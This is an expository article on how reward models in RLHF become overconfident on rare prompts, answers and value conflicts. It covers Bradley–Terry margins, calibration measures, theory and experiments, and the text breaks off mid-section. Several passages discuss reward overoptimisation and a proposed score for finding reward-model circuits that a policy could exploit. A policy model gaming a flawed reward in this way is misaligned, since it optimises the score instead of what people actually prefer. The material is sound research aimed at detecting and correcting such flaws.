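# Reward model overconfidence on rare situations and how to detect and correct it

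## Reward models, their confidence, and what counts as a rare situation

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement because a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read and rate. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to imitate them, and use it to score the other answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first encountered its results in ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' requests, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model being optimised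 is called the policy.

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers corresponds to a probability that people would prefer one to the other. Developers can check this probability against plenty of human labels for common kinds of prompts and answers. But they have few labels for training or checking the model on rare kinds, so it can assign a high probability to a wrong judgement without anyone noticing.

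### Learning from pairs of answers

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this type. They hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The contractors ranked the answers, and every ranking yielded all its possible pairs: six from four answers, 36 from nine. The data set covered 33,000 prompts. (The researchers first shuffled all the pairs together and found that the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because pairs from one ranking have so much in common. Keeping each prompt's pairs in one batch cured it.)

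The reward model is usually itself a language model with a new last layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number, r. To get from two such numbers to a preference, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For answers a and b to the same prompt, the probability that people prefer a is

p = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

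The difference r_a − r_b is the margin. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the model scores both answers in a pair equally, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on differences between scores.

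The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant c to every score for a prompt does not change the probability: (r_a + c) − (r_b + c) = r_a − r_b. Scores of 5 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 105 and 103. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, so the training data give no reason to think that an answer scoring 5 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 3 on another. A single score therefore does not correspond to a probability. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

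Doubling all the scores leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, but a margin of 2 becomes 4, and the model's confidence in the higher-scoring answer rises from 88% to 98%. A reward model can therefore rank answers correctly even when its confidence is wrong.

### Where the scores go

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process tends to drag the policy into odd territory where the scores stop meaning much, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, write the goal as maximising

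E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Compare two answers under that rule and the arbitrary constant cancels again, leaving a factor of e^(margin/β). With β = 1, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds of the better-scored answer by 7.4. Had the evidence warranted only 65% confidence, the margin would have been 0.62 and the factor 1.9. Exaggerated margins pass straight into the policy.

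Best-of-n is simpler and involves no further training. The policy draws n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so doubling every score would not change it. Confidence matters here when someone wants to know whether to trust the selected answer.

Developers also use reward model scores to clean preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) ran an independent reward model over public preference data sets and found a non-negligible number of pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher than the chosen one. It then kept pairs that had good prompts and whose chosen answer scored higher. This works as long as the reward model is right when its scores contradict a label. If the model is confidently wrong on a rare kind of prompt, this filtering would discard some of the few correct labels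 for such prompts.

### Confidence and calibration

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward model's confidence in a comparison as the larger of the two Bradley–Terry probabilities. Confidence runs from 50%, when the two scores are equal, towards 100%. The prediction is right if the human labeller preferred the higher-scored answer. A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence should be correct.

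A reward model that produces margins of about 2 has 88% confidence in those comparisons. If it agrees with human labels on only 65% of them, it is overconfident by 23 percentage points. It still does better than chance, but any downstream step that relies on its confidence uses 88% where the actual accuracy is 65%.

A reliability diagram shows such gaps by plotting accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model falls on the diagonal, while our example, with confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.65, falls well below it. In preference data, "a over b at 88%" and "b over a at 12%" are the same prediction, so *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways to estimate reward models' uncertainty, counts every pair in both orders. This makes its diagrams symmetric about the centre, and an overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right.

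The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |confidence_m − accuracy_m|.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the other 100 are overconfident by 23 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 2.3 points because it averages over all 1,000 predictions, so people who care about rare cases also want the error measured within groups.

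The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that a beats b and y is 1 if the labeller chose a and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to check that findings about image classifiers do not depend on ECE, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports both measures for reward models in control tasks. Our example model scores 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time. If its confidence had matched its 65% accuracy, it would have scored 0.23. A model that always answers 50% gives no information about which response is better, yet its ECE is zero when each pair counts in both orders, which is a good reason not to report ECE alone.

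Real systems, too, can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that miscalibration in neural networks could get worse even as their classification errors fell. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, turning their scores for four candidate answers into a probability that each was the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though not always. The relationship was closest on safety and on spotting off-topic answers, and loosest on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

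Calibration is always relative to a particular population of people and mix of comparisons. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) states that an AI judge calibrated on one distribution of comparisons may not be calibrated on another. Similarly, a good ECE on everyday prompts doesn't show that a reward model is calibrated on unusual ones.

Readers who go to the literature will find "reward calibration" used for quite different things, as Thies and colleagues also remark:

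- Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, mean the confidence that a policy states in its own answers. They attached high or low confidence ratings to identical answers, found that reward models scored the confident version higher, and changed the rewards to correct this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) continues that line of work.
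- In *InfAlign*, the "calibrated reward" is a rank, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that a given answer outscores. It can be 0.99 for an answer that people dislike.
- Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, mean subtracting a bias, such as a bonus for length, from the scores.
- *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) calls a reward model miscalibrated when its choice conflicts with the human majority, which is closer to plain error.

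From here on, "calibration" means how closely a reward model's confidence matches how often it is right, as in LeVine and colleagues.

### Three kinds of rarity

Researchers borrow the picture of a head and a tail from statistics. A few common kinds of case (the head) supply most of the training data, and a great many rare kinds (the tail) supply a little each. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, writes the inputs of a reward model as a mixture,

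p(x) = α · p_head(x) + (1 − α) · p_tail(x),

with α as the share of common cases. Liu asserts that the parts of the network that handle the tail get too little training signal and so tend towards overconfident and inconsistent predictions. That is a hypothesis. Liu's is a position paper and reports no experiments. The formula also lumps together situations that differ in ways that matter for measurement.

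A situation can be rare because its prompt is rare. In the InstructGPT data, 45.6% of users' prompts asked the model to generate text, while only 1.9% asked it to extract information from a text, and over 96% of the data set was in English. Truly rare prompts are even less common than 1.9%. A question in Welsh about an obscure tax rule might resemble nothing in the data. If so, it is better described as out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in training, though the boundary between having few similar examples and having none is blurry.

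An ordinary prompt can also be paired with a rare kind of answer. LeVine and colleagues tested rare prompts and rare answers separately by translating only the prompts or only the answers of an English data set into other languages. Dialect is a more natural example. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives partial evidence, from reward models whose training data are public, that text in African American Language is rare in preference data. Reinforcement learning makes rare answers hard to avoid because the policy keeps changing. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from earlier, supervised versions of the model, so the reward model later had to score answers from a policy that was less represented in its training data.

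The last kind of rare situation is one in which two common values conflict. A reward model may have seen thousands of comparisons decided by helpfulness and thousands decided by avoiding harm, but hardly any in which the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. Ouyang and colleagues faced this conflict when users asked for something potentially harmful. They had labellers prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the "right" answer to the same comparison could differ between the two. Such cases are harder to count than rare languages or topics because the wording of the text may not reveal the conflict.

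### Too little data, or people who disagree

A confidence near 50% can have two causes. The model may have been trained on too few similar cases to predict which answer people prefer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more labels would reduce. Or people may disagree about which answer is better, in which case more labels would measure the split more precisely but not remove it.

Ten reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points might all give the first answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. On another pair, five might give 90% and five 10%, which also averages 50%. *RewardUQ* separates such cases with a standard formula, in which the total variance of the label equals the variance of the models' predictions plus the average variance within each prediction. The total is 0.25 for both pairs. For the first, all of it is within the predictions, as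 one would expect from a real split in opinion. For the second, 0.09 is within the predictions and 0.16 comes from disagreement between the models, a sign that the data did not settle the question. A 50% from a single reward model could reflect either a split in opinion or a lack of evidence, and telling them apart takes several models or a substitute that needs less compute.

Even trained labellers often disagree. Those who worked on InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison divided people in the same proportion, that rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16. A reward model that was 95% confident on every comparison would then be overconfident, even if it always picked the response the majority preferred.

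The same ambiguity applies to the model that was right 65% of the time at 88% confidence. It may always pick the response most people prefer, with people split 65 to 35 on each pair, or people may all agree on every pair and the model gets 35% of them wrong. The calibration error is 23 points in both cases. More training data could correct the model's choices in the second case, but in the first it already makes the best choice available and only its margin needs to be smaller.

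## Why scarce data make a reward model overconfident

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A calibrated reward model would score A 0.85 higher than B, which corresponds to 70% confidence. With thousands of training labels for this pair, the model could learn a margin close to 0.85, but with only a handful, its margin will often be far off and, on average, too confident.

### A few labels that all agree

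If 70% of people would choose one answer and 30% the other, three independent labels all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, and five with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 0.17. When all the labels agree, as they must when there is only one, the data don't show that some people would have chosen the other answer.

Take one pair with k votes for A and m votes for B, and write z for A's margin over B. The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is −k log σ(z) − m log σ(−z), and its slope is

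(k + m) · σ(z) − k.

Training changes the margin z until the slope of the loss reaches zero, which happens where σ(z) = k / (k + m). The model's confidence then equals the winner's share of the votes, so four votes to one give 80%. But if B has no votes, the slope is −k · σ(−z), which is negative at every margin. Widening the margin therefore always lowers the loss, and no finite margin minimizes it.

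The push on the margin weakens as the margin grows. For a single label, the size of the loss's slope falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. But if training could move this one margin freely in tiny steps, one person's label would still bring the model to 90% confidence after ten units of training (steps times step size), 99% after 100 units and 99.9% after 1,000.

Averaging over every way the votes can fall gives the following, for pairs on which people split 70 to 30 and a model that fits each pair perfectly:

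| Labels per pair | Chance that all agree | Average confidence | Agreement with a new label | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 58.0% | 42.0 points |
| 3 | 37% | 79.0% | 61.4% | 17.6 points |
| 5 | 17% | 74.6% | 63.5% | 11.1 points |

Not every pair ends up overconfident. Three labels that split two to one in favour of A give 67%, which is slightly too low. Part of the average gap comes from a different problem, which is that a few labels sometimes favour the answer most people reject. (Data sets that record only the majority vote look unanimous however many people voted.)

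Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, proved how bad this overconfidence can get with three possible answers, each with its own score. Answer 1 has a true score of 1 and the other two have 0, so people prefer answer 1 to either of them with probability 0.73. The data compare answers 1 and 2 a thousand times, but answers 1 and 3 only once. The fitted margin between answers 1 and 2 is close to the true one. The margin between answers 1 and 3 goes to plus infinity if the labeller preferred answer 1, and to minus infinity if the labeller preferred answer 3, which happens with probability 0.27. In the second case, a policy that maximises the score chooses answer 3. For any data set of more than 500 comparisons, they construct an example of this type in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores have a loss on new comparisons that exceeds the true scores' loss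 by an arbitrarily large amount.

More data would fix this if every pair kept its share of the comparisons, because the fitted scores would converge to the true ones. In the construction, though, the rare pair's share shrinks as the data set grows, so its expected number of labels stays at one. A long tail could plausibly behave the same way, with each increase in data adding new rare kinds that have one or two labels each.

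### Why real margins stay finite

A real reward model uses the same weights for every comparison. Its last layer multiplies the hidden state h (the list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer inside the network) by a list of weights w, so the margin between answers a and b is w · (h_a − h_b). If thousands of other labels constrain the weights, one odd label about Welsh tax law can't push its pair's margin to infinity. But the common cases also largely determine the rare pair's margin. If polite, detailed answers usually win by 3 points, a polite, detailed answer about Welsh tax law may well lead by 3 points too, even though nobody has checked whether it is better. This inference from how the model works suggests that scarce data can produce overconfidence even when there are no rare labels to overfit.

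Shared weights limit the margins only while they can't fit every label at once. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the weights can fit every label. They assumed normally distributed inputs, noisy labels and at least as many effective parameters as training examples. Under those conditions, some choice of weights almost surely classifies the whole training set correctly, including the noisy labels. Gradient descent then settles on a direction for the weights while their size grows without limit. Wu and colleagues proved that with continued training, the gap between predicted and true probabilities never falls to zero and the expected loss on new data grows to infinity. A reward model with fixed hidden states would be a logistic regression of this kind on differences between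 hidden states. In practice, training also changes the hidden states, so the theorem is only a guide to how reward models behave.

Overconfidence can occur even when there are more examples than parameters. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident in this setting, even when the data follow a logistic model. The overconfidence appears at every confidence level between 50% and 100%, and the calibration error is on the order of d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. Ten times the data should therefore cut the error roughly tenfold.

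One of the two standard ways to limit the margins is to penalize large weights. In the one-pair example, adding 0.05 · z² to the loss limits the margin from a single label to about 1.6, or 84% confidence. The same penalty barely changes the confidence for a pair with 100 votes split 70 to 30, which stays at about 70%. A fixed penalty therefore reduces confidence more when there are few labels, as it should, although 84% is still high for one label.

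The other is to stop training early. Wu and colleagues proved that, in their setting and given enough data, gradient descent produces a calibrated model if it stops at the right time. They also showed that early stopping resembles a penalty on large weights. With matching settings, the two methods give weight vectors whose lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees. But the right time to stop depends on the true weights, which nobody knows. Developers can instead decide when to stop by watching the loss on held-out data, but if those data consist mostly of common prompts, the stopping time they choose will suit common prompts.

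Zhu and colleagues worked out that when all scores start equal, the first training step moves each answer's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In their example, answer 1 has about 460 net wins, while answer 3 has one net win or one net loss, depending on its only label. Answer 1 therefore leads answer 3 by nearly the same amount either way, so the single label is harmless at this step. The margins are still wrong, however. Answer 1 leads answer 2 by about twice as much as it leads answer 3, even though both true margins are 1, because answer 2 has lost so many recorded comparisons.

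Their experiments with real networks showed the same general pattern. They trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on labels from a larger reward model, and the test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data. Their remedy, which gives the paper its title, gradually replaces each label with a blend of the label and the model's own prediction. With suitable settings, a rare pair's label fades to 50/50 before its margin has moved far, while a common pair's margin reaches the right value before its label has changed much. When they used this method, the test loss kept falling until training converged.

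How far training moves a margin depends on the answers being compared as well as the number of labels. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) breaks the size of each update into the prediction error and the distance between the two answers' hidden states. If the hidden states are nearly the same, the two answers' contributions almost cancel and the model learns little from the label. A safe and an unsafe answer that differ in style as well as content therefore produce a larger update than a correct answer and a wrong one that looks much like it. So a rare label might leave the margin near zero in one case and large in another.

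### Large hidden states

An answer's score is the product of the weight vector's length, the hidden state's length, and how well their directions line up. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, checked which of these grows during training. The weight vector's length stayed at about 1. The distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers kept increasing, much more for some pairs than for others. Hong and colleagues argue that this growing spread in the lengths of hidden states is the main source of what they call overoptimisation, in which a reward model keeps getting better on familiar material while its accuracy elsewhere stalls or falls.

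They propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. Training proceeds in batches of comparisons, and they add to the loss

λ · (average score of all the answers in the batch)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since only differences between scores affect the fit, pushing the average towards zero costs nothing.

To test it, they trained Llama and Qwen models of various sizes on 51,200 comparisons between answers from 17 language models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" preferences. They then tested on new prompts, on answers from four language models that had contributed nothing to the training data, and on both together. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Results for the 3-billion-parameter models were:

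| Model and training | New prompts | New answer sources | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ordinary loss | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5, with penalty | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |
| Llama 3.2, ordinary loss | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
| Llama 3.2, with penalty | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |

The gains are consistent but small. When both prompts and sources are new, Qwen's score rises from 0.587 to 0.611, which means it puts about 81% of pairs in the right order instead of about 79%. In the same comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved only in the fourth decimal place, from a score of about 0.557. Unfamiliar answers lowered performance more than unfamiliar prompts did in every model tested.

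In one experiment, a loss that pushes chosen and rejected scores even further apart made the ranking worse than the ordinary loss did, as Hong and colleagues had predicted. In another, dividing out the size of the scores made the ranking worse still. The size evidently carries some information about which answer is better, because removing it should have helped if large scores were only a distortion.

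Hong and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a public data set of about 80,000 comparisons and compared it with the data set developers' own reward model. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates easy comparisons from hard ones with subtle differences, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy ones from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 70.1% to 70.0%. They consider this a good trade because earlier work had found that accuracy on hard comparisons predicts how well a policy turns out, while accuracy on easy ones hardly does.

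They also trained a small policy using the reward model with a medium penalty. Its answers had an average reported length of 1,337, in characters or tokens, compared with 2,180 for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers and the score corrects for length, its win rate was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the other policy. The "7% increase" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase, equivalent to 0.6 percentage points.

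The reason the penalty works is less clear. Hong and colleagues describe it as acting on each extreme score in proportion to its size, but their formula squares the average of the batch, so a batch with scores of +10 and −10 incurs no penalty. The spread in hidden-state lengths did shrink in their measurements, but the formula doesn't explain why. All of these experiments measured ranking or policy quality, never calibration. Overconfidence is inferred by analogy with ordinary classifiers, where earlier researchers had linked it to growing output magnitudes. The analogy is reasonable because larger margins do mean higher confidence, but whether that confidence is excessive also depends on accuracy.

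### What the base model supplies

When the preference data contain little information about a question, the reward model still has to produce a score. Biases that the underlying language model learned from pretraining on a huge amount of text can then determine that score.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leanings in ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They posed 54 variations of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead, and ranked candidate words by score. Psychologists have compiled lists of words about agency, meaning individual achievement and freedom, and about communion, meaning relationships with others. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than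 Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even in versions without instruction training. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Llama gave its top score to "Freedom", and the one built on Gemma gave its top score to "Love".

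To find out how much preference data it takes to remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one on Llama 3.2 3B and one on Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They trained some pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback data set, and another pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork data set. In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Across the runs, the gap was smaller with more data, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice of data set made little difference.

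That figure doesn't hold for every model. A reward model built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models built on Llama and Gemma still differed strongly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developers used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and this may have preserved its leanings too.

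These runs are the most direct evidence that something other than preference labels shapes a reward model's scores when labels are scarce. They support a claim about the model's values but not yet about its confidence, because Christian and colleagues recorded how the words ranked, not how large the margins were or how often people would agree. Still, one can infer that a lead of 2 means the same confidence whether it came from thousands of labels or from the base model's pretraining. The 100,000 comparisons also covered many topics, so probably far fewer concerned love and freedom. A rare value conflict might need targeted labels more than a larger general data set.

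### Far from the training data

Networks can also be highly confident about inputs unlike any they were trained on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a common family of classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear steps divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

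If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where each class score has the form α · (a fixed number) + (a constant). The difference between two class scores then grows linearly with α, unless their fixed numbers are equal. As a result, the classifier's confidence in one class approaches 100% for almost every direction x. This confidence comes from extending a linear function to inputs far from any labeled data.

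Hein and colleagues point out that dividing all the scores by a temperature doesn't help, because a line with half the slope still goes to infinity. They also proved that radial basis function networks, which measure closeness to training examples, avoid this problem by spreading their confidence almost evenly over the classes when an input is far from all of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score comes to dominate the others far from the data. The Bradley–Terry formula has only two outcomes, so a reward model would need a third, such as "no basis for a judgement", to use this idea.

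Almost all current reward models are transformers, and the theorem doesn't cover them. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, up to a maximum length, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and a question can't be multiplied by 1,000. Attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, isn't piecewise linear, and transformers also rescale their hidden states between layers. Hein and colleagues say the theorem doesn't directly apply even to images, because pixel values have a limited range, though the same idea can still help find images that get high confidence.

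The training loss doesn't directly constrain the margin for comparisons outside the data, and the last layer of a reward model is linear. If an unusual answer produces a large hidden state that lines up with the weights, it gets a large score. Hong and colleagues found that the range of hidden-state lengths shifted on unfamiliar material under the ordinary loss, so this possibility is not only theoretical. But an unusual answer might equally produce a hidden state that hardly lines up with the weights, and the margin would then be near zero, appropriately indicating low confidence. The structure of the network doesn't determine which case is more common, and measurements on unfamiliar text are mixed.

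Rare answers may also distort a comparison more than rare prompts do, because both answers share the same prompt. If a rare prompt raises or lowers both scores equally, the margin between them stays the same, whereas a rare answer affects only its own score. This could be part of why unfamiliar answers hurt ranking more than unfamiliar prompts in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, though they didn't test that explanation.

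### Circuits for rare cases

Liu's hypothesis about undertrained parts of the network builds on research that found sets of neurons scattered through language models that respond mainly to rare words. Liu expects reward models to have similar circuits for rare preference situations, but the position paper contains no experiments showing that they do.

Liu writes the score as a weighted sum of the activations of the circuits, plus a remainder. A circuit counts as specialised for the tail if its average activation, ignoring sign, is higher on rare inputs than on common ones by more than a threshold τ. The paper then gives a bound on the model's error on rare inputs:

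L_tail ≤ L_head + C · √(|C_tail| · log(1/δ)) / √N_tail + β · Div(C_tail, C_head).

Here L_head is the error on common inputs, |C_tail| is the number of specialised circuits, N_tail is the number of rare training examples, and C and β are constants. In bounds of this form, δ is the probability that the bound fails. Div stands for how differently the rare-case and common-case circuits behave, but Liu doesn't specify how to calculate it. Four times as many rare examples would halve the middle term, which fits the experience that more data help. However, Liu states the bound without proof, and it concerns error, not confidence, so a model could satisfy it and still be overconfident on every rare prompt.

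The paper also proposes a vulnerability score for finding the circuits that a policy could most easily exploit:

Vuln = α · (1 − consistency) + β · sensitivity + γ · (1 − coverage).

Consistency is high if a circuit responds similarly to rare inputs with similar meanings. Sensitivity is how much the reward changes after a small change to the circuit's activation. Coverage is the share of rare inputs that activate the circuit at all. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. Liu writes that high consistency indicates exploitable uncertainty, but in the formula low consistency raises the score. The formula makes more sense, since a circuit that responds erratically to near-identical inputs is less trustworthy. Coverage is also a problem, because a circuit that handles one rare topic well would still score as vulnerable for being inactive on all the others.

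A rare preference situation also need not involve rare words. People can express a conflict between helpfulness and harm in common words, and we would then not expect a circuit for rare words to respond. An experimenter could test the conjecture, as Liu describes, by finding neurons whose average activation differs between common and rare comparisons, altering their activations, and seeing whether the scores change. To connect the result to overconfidence, the experimenter would also need human labels for the rare comparisons, to check whether the circuits that move the margins most are the ones that cause the confident mistakes.

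## Measured calibration on unfamiliar prompts and responses

An unusual response can produce a large or tiny margin, so theory alone can't settle whether reward models are overconfident on unfamiliar text. Researchers have published a fair amount on reward models' accuracy on such text, but much less on whether confidence drops when accuracy does.

### The first calibration plots

Some of the earliest measurements are in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on conversations between crowdworkers and language models. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two replies and picked the more helpful one or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. To measure calibration, the researchers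 held back 35% of the comparisons instead of their usual 5% and plotted accuracy against the margin.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident: they were right a little more often than their margins implied. So a reward model trained in the ordinary way can be well calibrated on familiar material. Bai and colleagues trusted the probabilities only for text like the training data, for people like their crowdworkers, and for scores within the range they had tested.

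They also write that their reward models become less calibrated at high scores, but they describe measuring accuracy, which fell when they kept only pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold. They point out that two very good answers tend to have similar scores. With such a small margin, even a perfectly calibrated model would be right less often.

The same paper gives limited evidence about unfamiliar answers. The largest reward model got 86% of comparisons right on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it was confidently wrong on three of them. In each, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was fluent and misleading. The worst error was on a question about how American presidential elections work. One reply apologised for not knowing. The other was a polished account which said that there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of them (there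 are 538, and a candidate needs 270), and the reward model scored it much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that reply, whereas all the answers in the training data came from language models, and Bai and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the mistake. That is plausible, but three examples aren't enough to tell whether the cause was unfamiliar writing or simply a failure to check facts.

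### Translating the prompt, the answer or both

LeVine and colleagues ran the most direct test. They tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant built on the language model DeBERTa-v3-large, using comparisons between summaries of English texts. Then they machine-translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, German or Spanish. They kept the original labels, assuming that a better summary is still better in translation.

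You can't tell from an ECE whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but the model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than the ECE. The last column below adds accuracy and ECE to give the highest possible average confidence. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals that maximum.

| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
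|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

Translating the prompts slightly improved calibration. Accuracy fell by 2 points and, on that reading of the last column, confidence fell by nearly 6, which reduced the model's initial overconfidence. Translating the answers lowered accuracy by more than 6 points but barely changed confidence. Results were almost the same for all three languages. With English prompts, the ECE was 20.4% for French answers, 20.5% for German and 19.2% for Spanish.

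Translation changes the whole text, so LeVine and colleagues also made text unfamiliar by degrees. For each word, with some probability, they inserted a random word, deleted the word or replaced it with a random one, and they repeated everything ten times. At a rate of 25%, a sentence asking whether a relationship could be fixed contained the words "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid". When they damaged the answers lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. With heavier damage, confidence dropped sharply, closing the gap with accuracy. The model was better calibrated on the most scrambled answers than on intact ones.

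That last result is less reassuring than it sounds. When two summaries are both nonsense, neither is better, and LeVine and colleagues say it's unclear whether the original labels still apply. A model that gives every such pair about 50% will be right about half the time and get an excellent ECE. That is the right behaviour, but these pairs are the easy case. The dangerous answers look normal enough to get a decisive score but are strange enough for the score to be wrong. The translated answers in this experiment were of this kind, and the results for them resembled those for answers with about 15% of the words disturbed. LeVine and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to represent French and English text in similar ways during pretraining on many languages, so French was only mildly unfamiliar to it.

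Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy and confidence less than the researchers had expected. It is hard to judge a summary without the text it summarises, so the model was presumably scoring answers largely on how they read. A model that relies little on the prompt won't be affected much by a strange one. The good calibration on translated prompts may therefore come from a weakness of this reward model, and rare prompts might affect a model more if it relies more on the prompt.

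These numbers should also be treated with caution because they come from one small model and one summarisation data set. French, German and Spanish are among the most common languages on the internet, and translating an English request into one of them doesn't make it a request that few people ever make. Machine translation also introduces errors, which may have made some of the better summaries worse. LeVine and colleagues call their work a baseline and leave other models and changes of style or subject to future research. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a newer reward model.

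### Detecting unfamiliar text from the scores

The same paper tests a cheap warning signal, the energy score, which other researchers had developed for classifiers. For answers a and b it is

energy = −log(e^(r_a) + e^(r_b)).

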